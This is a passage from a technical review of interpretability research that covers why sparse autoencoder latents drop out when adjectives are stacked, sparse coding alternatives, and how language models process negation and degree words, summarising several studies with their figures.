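Training rewards an SAE for using few latents at a time, which can cause feature absorption when one feature implies another. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) points out that India implies Asia. If each has its own latent, every text about India activates both. But if the decoder direction of the India latent also includes the Asia direction, the SAE can rebuild the same activation with the India latent alone. The Asia latent then activates on text about Asia, except when the text is about India.

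*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates feature absorption in a toy model with four known features, one of which occurs only when another, more general feature is present. The sparse autoencoder's latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction became a combination of both features. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the autoencoder's training loss in this setting, so better training wouldn't remove it.

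Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that activates on 95% of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. To detect such gaps, the benchmark trains a probe for the first letter. It then looks for words where the main latents fail to fully represent that letter and another latent, with a direction similar to the probe's, makes up the difference.

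Every yellow shovel is a shovel, so adjective phrases have the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption. But absorption would require a latent for yellow shovels, and an SAE with 16,000 latents can't have one for every pair of words. If absorption caused most of the losses, common phrases such as "red wine" should lose more latents than rare ones. Each lost latent should also have a replacement whose decoder direction includes the lost latent's direction. In a stack, most of the loss should occur when the first adjective is added, because few longer combinations are common enough to have their own latents.

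Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss. Most of the loss comes with the first adjective, but later adjectives still remove a substantial share, and the losses follow similar trends in SAEs designed to reduce absorption.

In feature splitting, the general latent is missing altogether, rather than just having gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks in larger SAEs. If "shovel" had split into latents for snow shovels and garden shovels, the bare noun might activate the garden one. "Red plastic shovel" could activate the snow one instead, without any change in how the model represents shovels in general.

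### Latents for whole combinations

An SAE can also learn a latent for a combination of features that don't imply each other. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The SAE then rebuilds the activation equally well with one active latent rather than two.

An SAE needs many more latents to represent every combination than to represent the parts separately. Separate latents for 10 colours and 20 nouns total 30, while latents for every pair total 200. Adding five ages raises those totals to 35 and 1,000. So an SAE with spare capacity may learn latents for pairs, but it is unlikely to learn many for longer stacks.

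The main evidence for composed latents comes from SAEs trained on the latents of other SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* summarises this work as showing that a single latent can often be approximated as a mixture of a few simpler ones. Grindrod cautions that the underlying study covered only two SAEs.

If an SAE had a "yellow shovel" latent, adding "yellow" to "shovel" would switch off the plain shovel latent and switch on the composed one. Stacks create a further problem. If the SAE also had an "old shovel" latent, activating both composed latents on "old yellow shovel" would give

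$$(\text{old}+\text{shovel}) + (\text{yellow}+\text{shovel}) = \text{old}+\text{yellow}+2\,\text{shovel}$$

which counts the shovel twice. To rebuild the activation accurately, the SAE would have to weaken both latents or combine one of them with a plain adjective latent. Latents could therefore switch on and off along the chain even if the model simply added the words' features.

### Latents that mix correlated features

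Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents and uses one for several correlated features. Suppose it has one latent for both shovels and digging, and digging accompanies 80% of shovels. If every feature has strength 1 when present, the direction that minimises the squared error is

$$\text{shovel} + 0.8\,\text{digging}$$

The average squared error along the digging direction is then 0.16, compared with 0.8 for a latent that omits digging and 0.2 for one that always includes it fully.

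If the latent's detector points the same way and the two directions don't overlap, the detector gives 1.8 for a shovel with digging and 1.0 for one without. The latent could switch off for a broken shovel simply because the model no longer associates the shovel with digging. Under this explanation, the losses should depend on the adjective's meaning, so "broken" should cause more of them than "yellow". Further adjectives should add to the losses if they change other typical properties, and narrow SAEs should lose more latents than wide ones.

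In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found this kind of mixture in an SAE with 512 latents. One latent for words beginning with "a" contained 0.91 units of the general "a" direction and small amounts of the directions for "as", "ab", "ap" and "ah". They measured these amounts using the latents of a much larger SAE as stand-ins for the model's real features. Their example involves spelling, and nobody seems to have measured such mixtures in latents for adjective phrases.

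### Why a sum can be hard to take apart

Absorption, splitting, composition and hedging are all faults in what the SAE has learned to detect. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether a probe or an SAE can recover features from a new combination, assuming an activation really is a sum of features.

They start from the claim that a feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, it can add up concept directions, but no matrix can recover every concept from the sum. Recovery is possible only if few concepts are active at once, and it usually requires a nonlinear method. With a million concepts, of which 100 are active, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. Their experiments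 suggest doubling the nonlinear figure to about 1,840, which is still well below the 4,096 entries in a typical activation vector.

They illustrate the problem with three concepts in two dimensions. Here is a version with invented numbers:

$$\text{old}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{yellow}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{broken}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Suppose everything in the training data is either old and yellow or yellow and broken. A probe for "old" that computes $x_1 + 0.58x_2$ gives 1 for each unit of old, 0 for yellow and −1 for broken. With a cutoff of 0.5, it makes no mistakes on the training data. But something with 0.9 units of old and 0.6 of broken scores 0.3, so the probe fails to detect that it is old.

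The information is still there. The activation is (0.6, −0.52), and only "broken" can make the second number negative. If at most two concepts are present, and none in a negative amount, the only solution is 0.6 units of "broken" and 0.9 of "old".

Sparse coding finds such solutions. For each activation *y*, it searches for latent values *h* that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Wh\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

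where *W* is the dictionary, meaning the list of latent directions, and λ penalises large or numerous latent values. An algorithm called FISTA starts with every latent at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them all to reduce the error and sets small values to zero. In the digging example, it could recognise that two units of yellow account for the −0.3 and restore digging to nearly 1.2. An ordinary SAE encoder can't make this correction, because it calculates all its readings in one step.

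### What the sparse coding experiments found

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with known concepts. Most experiments had 10 active concepts per activation, with random strengths between 0 and 1. The task was to detect whether one chosen concept had a strength above 0.5. In training, that concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in testing only with those from the other half.

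They measured accuracy on this task and how well each method recovered all the concepts. The recovery score is the average correlation between the true concept strengths and the best-matching latents, so 1 is perfect.

With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every scale from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the problem is solvable if the directions are known. The researchers also tried learning the dictionary by alternating between FISTA and updates to the directions. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. At 10,000 concepts, its recovery score fell to about 0.3.

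More training data didn't help the SAEs much. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the alternating method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Top-k and ReLU SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a JumpReLU SAE got worse. On new combinations, the alternating method was 88% accurate, the linear probe was 68% accurate, and every SAE was less accurate than the probe.

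The researchers tested whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the poor recovery by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, typically staying between 0.15 and 0.4. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, whose directions are often wrong.

The top-k SAE is an important exception, because its encoder seems to have been a larger problem than its dictionary. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary allowed a recovery score of about 0.87, but only about half the latents its encoder activated were correct. The paper is inconsistent about larger scales. The text reports that the top-k dictionary's advantage disappears, while a figure caption puts its average cosine above 0.9 throughout.

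The results for large numbers of concepts are hard to generalise, because the researchers used only 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 concepts and 10 active at a time, each concept appears in about five examples on average. Real SAEs are usually trained on far more data. The experiment that varied the amount of data shows that the shortage of data isn't the whole explanation, but it used only 100 concepts.

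These results seem to conflict with those of Bolik and colleagues, whose toy models showed SAEs preserving unions well. But they used easier models and didn't withhold combinations. They also compared the latents for a pair of features with the latents for each feature alone, without checking whether any latent matched a true feature, so an SAE can do well on their comparison even if it has learned the wrong directions.

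Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained dictionaries on activations from two language models, then used the latents to classify texts from eight datasets.

| Model | Alternating method | SAE | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the alternating method beat the top-k SAE on all eight datasets, but it beat a linear probe by an average of only 0.17 points. These tests didn't withhold any combinations, so they show that sparse coding works on real activations but not that it handles new phrases better.

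The proposed remedy is to use sparse coding for each input and develop better ways of learning large dictionaries. An SAE can help with the learning by providing a starting point. The alternating method reached a recovery score of 0.94 within five rounds when it started from a top-k SAE's directions, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. The main drawback is speed, since FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 steps per input.

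In these experiments, none of which involves adjectives, latents can be wrong or missing even when the underlying activation is an exact sum of features. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped adding features.

### Would a different autoencoder keep the noun's latents?

A Tree SAE builds hierarchy into the latents. Each latent can have a parent, and Cao and colleagues set its value to zero unless the parent is active:

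$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x) = f_{\text{child}}(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[f^*_{\text{parent}}(x)>0\big]$$

One training method has the SAE reconstruct the activation from the general latents alone and again with each more specific level added. This encourages a general "parent" latent and its more specific "child" to jointly represent the specific concept.

The Tree SAE was tested on one layer of GPT-2 Small, mostly with 24,000 latents. It had much less absorption and splitting than a top-k SAE, and more meaningful parent-child pairs than the other designs. Pairs were judged partly by whether both latents pointed towards the child concept, because unrelated latents can also be active together. For example, one latent for times and dates was always active alongside a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Tree SAEs still contain some mismatched pairs and many latents that never activate.

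If "yellow shovel" were a child of "shovel", it couldn't switch its parent off by absorbing it. But the parent could still drop below its cutoff for another reason, which would switch off its children too. Adjective phrases also don't form a tree, because a latent for yellow shovels belongs under both "yellow" and "shovel", and each latent can have only one parent.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) list the concepts in advance instead of using learned latents, and give each concept a block of 10 values. The values are zero if the concept is absent and otherwise the same in every prompt. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder so that together they rebuild the prompt's embedding.

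Because a block always has the same values, the decoder always turns it into the same vector *v*. The method is therefore equivalent to addition:

$$\hat{x} = v_{\text{blond hair}} + v_{\text{blue eyes}} + v_{\text{on horseback}} + \dots$$

The union of properties holds by design, so adding one concept cannot make another disappear. The test is whether the sum works in place of the embedding.

The researchers trained the system on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They then changed brown hair to blond for blue-eyed characters, in settings where the training prompts never combined blond hair with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. The prompts also described clothes, objects and surroundings, so the test involved several modifiers at once. However, the researchers judged the images by eye, and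 they acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

### Do general latents come back in larger SAEs?

Peng and colleagues argue that the faults of ordinary SAEs may be temporary. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic features" from a fixed list. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this list is unique in the sense that any shorter list that rebuilds every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

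Real SAEs are too small to represent every atomic feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a good SAE should still recover the most common ones, and that larger SAEs should recover more. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 features, although SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

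The theory was tested on two text embedding models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent SAE had a close match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method of finding directions.

The most relevant result is about general latents that disappear and return. The table shows what share of the words with each beginning activated the general latent for "a".

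| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium SAE had specific latents that mixed the general direction with a specific one, such as 0.85 units of "ab" and 0.36 of "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In their example, an SAE with one latent available learns "pet", one with two learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", and one with three can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

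The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest one. The limit on active latents may therefore matter more than the total number of latents.

For adjective phrases, the theory suggests that losses due to molecules should shrink in SAEs that are large and allow enough active latents. If the losses persisted in such SAEs, the model would be a more likely cause. Even a complete list of atomic features wouldn't guarantee a union, because a model could use different atoms for "yellow shovel" and "shovel". Peng and colleagues tested embeddings of whole texts, not the residual stream at a noun, and none of their tests varied the modifiers.

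### Are features the parts of meaning?

Grindrod uses the same faults in an argument about linguistic meaning. Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. SAE features suggest an alternative, in which "king" is built from basic meanings such as masculine, royal and leader.

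One argument for the alternative is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding latents, so the latents must be parts of the activations. Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild something from pieces doesn't make the pieces meaningful. If you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical and could be reused to rebuild other words, but they wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings.

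Grindrod then looks at a random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B. The things they detect include references to roofs, sports injuries and video compression standards, which hardly look like basic meanings. Absorption produces latents such as "women's names that aren't Lily". Larger SAEs may replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square", which is even less basic. Grindrod concludes that, provided features can be counted, they are meaningful units alongside words, with their own places in the network of similarities.

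The best reply to holism comes from Peng and colleagues' results, though they don't discuss holism themselves. Absorbed and composed latents may result from a limited SAE, and general latents can return as the SAE grows. The overlap between SAEs trained on different texts also suggests that many latents reflect something stable in the model.

This answers Grindrod's objection that larger SAEs move away from basic parts, but not his paper analogy, because the same printed columns would also turn up in different collections of words. Some of the stable latents are also very specific, such as one for species of milkvetch, a plant. So a language model could have a fixed list of features that aren't the basic parts of meaning.

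The outcome of this debate matters less for stacked modifiers than it may seem, because a model can combine "old", "yellow" and "shovel" by a regular rule whether or not "shovel" itself breaks down into simpler meanings.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start with a latent that is active on "shovel" and silent on "yellow shovel", and train a probe for the property it seems to detect. They could then look for the property at the noun in "yellow shovel" and run FISTA with the SAE's own dictionary. The expected results are:

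| Test on "yellow shovel" | The model dropped the feature | Another latent took over | The encoder missed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the property | absent | present | present |
| Other latents along the probe's direction | little | a lot | little |
| FISTA with the same dictionary | latent stays off | latent usually stays off | latent returns |
| Larger SAE with more active latents | no matching latent is active | a general latent may return | uncertain |

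The probe could fail on new combinations, just as an SAE can, so researchers should train it on many nouns and adjectives. Before using it, they should check it on other phrases where the property is known to be present. FISTA's penalty can also switch off weak latents, so they should check that its results hold for several values of λ.

Researchers should repeat these tests on each latent as more adjectives are added, from "yellow shovel" to "old yellow shovel" and so on. If FISTA recovers the missing latents after one adjective but not after three, the model may be dropping the noun's features only in longer phrases. Testing a version of each phrase with filler words would show how much of the change comes from the extra text.

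Researchers could check whether the model still uses the feature by removing its direction from the activation at "shovel" and asking the model what the object is for. If the answer no longer mentions digging, the feature still affected the answer after its latent switched off. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. Later computation can also make features reinforce or suppress each other, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out.

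## Do negation, degree words and words like "fake" compose in the same way?

"Yellow" has a content of its own, which it brings to every noun. "Not" has none. A state of matter that is not a gas might be a solid, and a city that is not in Asia might be in America, but neither solids nor America belong to the meaning of "not". If a model simply added a "not" vector, then

$$r(\text{not gas}) - r(\text{gas}) = r(\text{not in Asia}) - r(\text{in Asia})$$

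and nothing in the shared difference could name solids in one case and America in the other. The model would still have to work out what "not gas" leaves.

The effects of degree words and words like "fake" also depend on the word being modified. "Very" has to shift "good" and "bad" in opposite directions, and "fake" removes different properties from a gun and a passport. Researchers have studied negation far more closely than the other two, and almost all the evidence from inside models concerns one modifier at a time.

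### How six models respond to "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. They put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and replacing "indeed" with "not" should lead to "dog". The filler word "indeed" keeps the two prompts the same length, a control that Bolik and colleagues' adjective chains lacked.

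A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as accurate if the right answer had a higher logit than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the scores in the right direction:

$$\big[\ell(\text{dog}) - \ell(\text{frog})\big]_{\text{not}} > \big[\ell(\text{dog}) - \ell(\text{frog})\big]_{\text{indeed}}$$

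Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not". The model is sensitive to the negation but still answers "frog".

| Model | Accuracy with "indeed" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
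| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because a shift of any size counts. But the shifts aren't noise, since when the researchers replaced the two answers with random tokens, an average shift as large as the real one occurred in fewer than 0.2% of trials.

Zhou and colleagues think the accuracy near 50% comes from a bias towards words that usually go with the negated word, rather than from guessing. For example, a model may complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Checkpoints from OLMo 2's training support this, because the model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. If it had only been guessing, its accuracy would have stayed near 50%.

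The bias seems to come from attention in later layers. The researchers switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting each position attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no information about the question. This raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, and by that layer accuracy on the "indeed" prompts had almost reached its normal level.

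These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried every layer and reported the best result on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong. Even so, the models evidently compute something useful about "not" that their final answers often don't reflect.

### From "not" to the answer

A model could compute a phrase like "a state of matter that is not gas" in two obvious ways. In suppression, it activates candidates for "a state of matter" and then suppresses those related to "gas". In construction, it builds a representation of "not gas" that directly promotes "solid" and "liquid". Construction is closer to what "composition" usually means, because it gives the negative phrase its own representation.

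Zhou and colleagues looked for both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first trained a linear classifier to detect whether the prompt contained "not", using the vector at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "gas". In Llama, the classifier was almost perfect by layer 4, so early attention copies a "not" signal to the word it applies to. Like a probe for "yellow" at "shovel", this result shows only that the information is present.

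To find out what the model does with the signal, they changed activations at the last token of the prompt, where the answer appears. In one test, they copied the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the "indeed" prompt into the "not" prompt. In another, they switched off attention in those layers. Both interventions reduced accuracy most around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers. Switching off attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, which fits the idea of a competing shortcut.

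They then used the logit lens, a method that converts an internal vector directly into scores for the next token. The middle-layer attention outputs promoted "solid" on "not gas", "America" on "not in Asia", and "inland" on "not located near the ocean". Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the ten most promoted tokens at each layer from 10 to 18. For more than 80% of the prompts, it found at least one token related to the negated phrase's opposite or alternatives. The most suppressed tokens included words related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", on more than 30% of the prompts. In both cases the evidence peaked at layer 14.

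Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods and rely more on construction. The evidence that they use both is good, but the comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence that they rely more on construction. A prompt counts if any one of about 90 tokens matches, and far more words are compatible with "not in Asia" than are related to Asia. Some of the promoted words may also come from the rest of the question, since a question about states of matter could promote "solid" even without "not". Counting the same words on the "indeed" prompts would show how often this happens.

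The last step, from "solid" to a particular answer, happens in later feed-forward blocks. Using SAEs for Llama, the researchers found a latent that promotes "metal" and "silver" for things that are not gases at room temperature, and one that promotes "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. They inspected about 50 latents for each of 20 prompts and found latents like these for only eight. In many of the others, the important part of the activation was in the SAE's reconstruction error, which its latents don't capture.

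### Rejecting Madrid

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, reached a different conclusion using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their 105,048 examples come from six existing benchmarks and use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, and checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one.

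The eight models, which include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases on average. When an answer did change, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another city. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. Some repetitions may be due to the strangeness of the questions. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake.

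Yoon and colleagues studied the mechanism mainly in Gemma 3 12B, using only cases where negation worked. As in Zhou and colleagues' models, "not" affects the answer mostly through the words between it and the final position. Its effect first reaches words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, then the final position in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the final position contributes very little.

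At the final position, negation causes almost the same change whatever the question. The change for an individual question has an average cosine of 0.853 with the mean change. When the researchers subtracted the mean change from the vector, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. So a fixed "not" vector does exist in the model, even though it can't name the answer. It seems to work as a signal that alters what later layers do, in three ways:

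- Some attention heads (the separate units that make up attention in each layer) draw less on words such as "Spain", which weakens retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on the words that specify the type of answer, which promotes cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the feed-forward blocks promote a favourite answer of that type, such as "Paris".

The model often favours the same answer whichever one it has to avoid, which works unless the favoured answer is the one to avoid. In those cases Gemma changed its answer 34.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% in other cases. Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions widened the gap, to 18.8% and 94.8%, apparently by teaching the model to rely on a few stock answers.

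The signal is also present when the model fails, but its effect is weaker. One head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Doubling the change in the selected neurons made the model abandon its original answer in about 41% of the failed cases.

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method. It takes the change that "not" already causes in the model's logits and exaggerates it:

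$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(\ell_{\text{negated}} - \ell_{\text{original}})$$

The model's scores already changed in the right direction, but not by enough. The multiplier β is just large enough for another token to overtake the original answer by a set margin, which grows with the model's original confidence. The model then learns to produce the exaggerated scores. Training on one benchmark raised the rate of changed answers on the other five from 46.9% to 85.0%.

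The two studies probably disagree partly because their examples negate different kinds of things. "Not a gas" leaves a small set of related alternatives, so a model can construct something like "solid", whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, and no compact concept covers them. Picking the same city by default is then sensible, as long as the model also checks that the city isn't Madrid. Yoon and colleagues found that this check was missing. Applying one method's tests to the other's questions, in the same model, would show whether this explanation is right.

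### A study of GPT-2 with a puzzling score

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, tried to identify the attention heads that handle negation in GPT-2 Small. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, with seven markers such as "never" and "cannot". For each pair they calculated a negation effect score for a target token *t*:

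$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

A negative score, which means the target becomes more likely after the negation, counts as success. By this standard, GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals and 60% of those about abilities, but only 25% of those about driving vehicles.

The standard is hard to follow. If the target is "Paris", a model that understands "The capital of France is not" should make "Paris" less likely, which gives a positive score. The average score for capitals was 2.04, so the negated text cut the target's probability by a factor of roughly eight. Unless the targets fit only the negated sentences, this looks more like sensitivity to negation than a failure to process it.

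The experiments on the model's components have the same problem. Al Mofael and colleagues inserted activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one. The effect was largest in the middle layers, especially for head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. They then tested the most influential heads together on 402 held-out sentences about abilities. Switching these heads off raised the score, and replacing their outputs with those from the affirmative sentence raised it further. Switching off random heads had no comparable effect.

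If every activation came from the affirmative sentence, the two probabilities would be equal and the score would be zero. The average score for ability sentences was already 0.96, so raising it moved it further from zero. The paper nevertheless interprets the higher scores as a drift towards the affirmative meaning. It also calls the replacement a "rescue", although it acknowledges that the replacement doesn't restore normal behaviour.

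On xNot360, a separate set of 360 more natural pairs, switching the heads off lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and the replacement gave 0.764. Both changes are tiny, and the first is in the opposite direction from before. The study is reasonable evidence that a few middle-layer heads affect GPT-2's response to negation in these templates, but it doesn't establish what those heads do.

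### One "not" for several languages

Translation gives a clearer view of the "not" signal, because a translator has to preserve negation but needn't work out which alternatives it leaves open. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied six models using simple sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each with an affirmative and a negated version, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight".

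They calculated one negation direction per language by averaging the difference in activations between the negative and affirmative versions of a sentence over 150 pairs. Then, while the model was translating a new sentence, they added the direction to its activations if the sentence was affirmative, or subtracted it if the sentence was negative. An intervention counted as successful only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the right language and otherwise kept its content. The test sentences used different verbs and other predicates from the pairs used to calculate the direction, so the experiment tests new combinations.

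They also looked for single SAE latents that respond more to negated sentences, and used their decoder directions in the same way. The table gives success rates for adding and removing negation. They took the directions from the language of the test sentence but chose the latents using only English.

| Model | English: direction | English: one latent | Vietnamese: direction | Vietnamese: one latent |
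|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0%, 88.0% | 96.0%, 91.0% | 83.0%, 95.9% | 91.0%, 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.0%, 93.0% | 97.0%, 95.0% | 97.0%, 93.9% | 93.0%, 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9%, 91.0% | 83.8%, 91.0% | 86.0%, 74.5% | 72.0%, 57.1% |

Random directions almost never worked. Directions from one language usually worked in the others, with average success rates between about 80% and 95% depending on the model. Cosine similarities between different languages' directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, so the languages share much of the direction but not all of it. The English directions and latents also worked on sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, and on 216 longer sentences derived from a standard translation benchmark, though Llama was less reliable on the longer ones.

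Gemma's latent is active mainly on the negation word, Llama's on words in the negated context, and Qwen's on both. A study that recorded activations only at the negated verb could therefore miss a latent like Gemma's.

These results support a simple form of addition for "not", because the same vector turns many sentences negative, including ones with new verbs. But the results don't show that the sum contains the meaning of the negative phrase. A model can translate "it is not a gas" correctly without representing "solid". Nguyen and colleagues tested only explicit verbal negation, so a prefix such as "un-" or a verb such as "fail" might work differently.

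The researchers added two, four or six times the average difference, and the result was still an ordinary negative sentence. The extra copies didn't cancel each other, so the direction seems to mark that a sentence is negated without counting how many times. If a model handled a second "not" by adding the same vector again, "not not happy" would just be strongly marked as negative. To get back to "happy", the model would have to remove the first mark or represent the two negations separately. Adding the direction to a sentence that is already negative would test this directly. Al Mofael and colleagues list double negation as future work, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues test it.

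One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples contains two modifiers. A Chinese sentence says that some colleagues do not often order takeout, and Qwen3 4B normally translates "not often" as "rarely". After the researchers subtracted the negation direction, the model translated the phrase as "often", as expected if it represents "not" and "often" separately. The paper presents this as one of 44 Chinese sentences that the models translated without an explicit "not". The intervention reversed the meaning in 68.2% of them, but the paper doesn't report results separately for those with stacked modifiers.

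### Degree words as multipliers

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) recounts Cliff's 1959 finding that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity in people's judgements. For example, if "good" is 1, "bad" is −1 and "extremely" multiplies by 1.5, then "extremely good" is 1.5 and "extremely bad" is −1.5. Adding a fixed amount can't intensify both adjectives. Adding 0.5 also makes "extremely good" 1.5, but it makes "extremely bad" −0.5, which is milder than "bad".

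Degree words may not all work the same way. *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019) notes that "completely" implies an upper limit and "very" does not. A model might therefore treat "completely full" and "very good" differently.

The most detailed account of how a network could multiply comes from before transformers dominated the field. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied networks that read a review word by word and keep a running state, in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They trained their main network to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Its state moves along a line as evidence accumulates, towards one end for words such as "awesome" and towards the other for words such as "awful".

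"Not" and "extremely" push the state off the line. This has little direct effect on the predicted sentiment, but it changes how the network responds to the next few words. After "extremely", both positive and negative words have a stronger effect. After "not", positive words become less positive or even negative, and negative words become more positive. The state drifts back to the line within about 5 to 10 words, which limits how many words the modifier can affect.

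The researchers described the change with a formula. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the next word's effect on the state, *h** a point on the line, and *h* the state just after a modifier. Then

$$J(h) = J(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h-h^*)\cdot m_p\big)\,A_p$$

Each term measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in a direction $m_p$ and adds a matching amount of a fixed matrix $A_p$. The formula accounts for 83% of the variation in *J* across modifiers with one term and 98% with three. So the modifier sets a few numbers that control a transformation shared by all modifiers. This needs far fewer parameters than Baroni and Zamparelli's approach, which uses a separate matrix for each adjective.

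Two dimensions contain 96.2% of the variance in the sideways pushes, with words such as "not" on one side and words such as "extremely" on the other. When the researchers removed these dimensions from the state at every step, the network lost the effects of modifiers but still added up the sentiment of individual words. The mechanism also explains most of the network's advantage over adding a fixed weight for each word, which gave 93.57% accuracy on the Yelp reviews. Including modifier effects, along with extra weight for words near the beginning and end, raised this to 95.63%, close to the network's 95.84%.

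Maheswaranathan and Sussillo present these effects for single modifiers. Their account suggests a problem for "not extremely good". "Not" and "extremely" push in opposite directions, so if their effects added together, they would partly cancel. The network would then respond to the phrase much as it does to plain "good", unless "not" also changed its response to "extremely".

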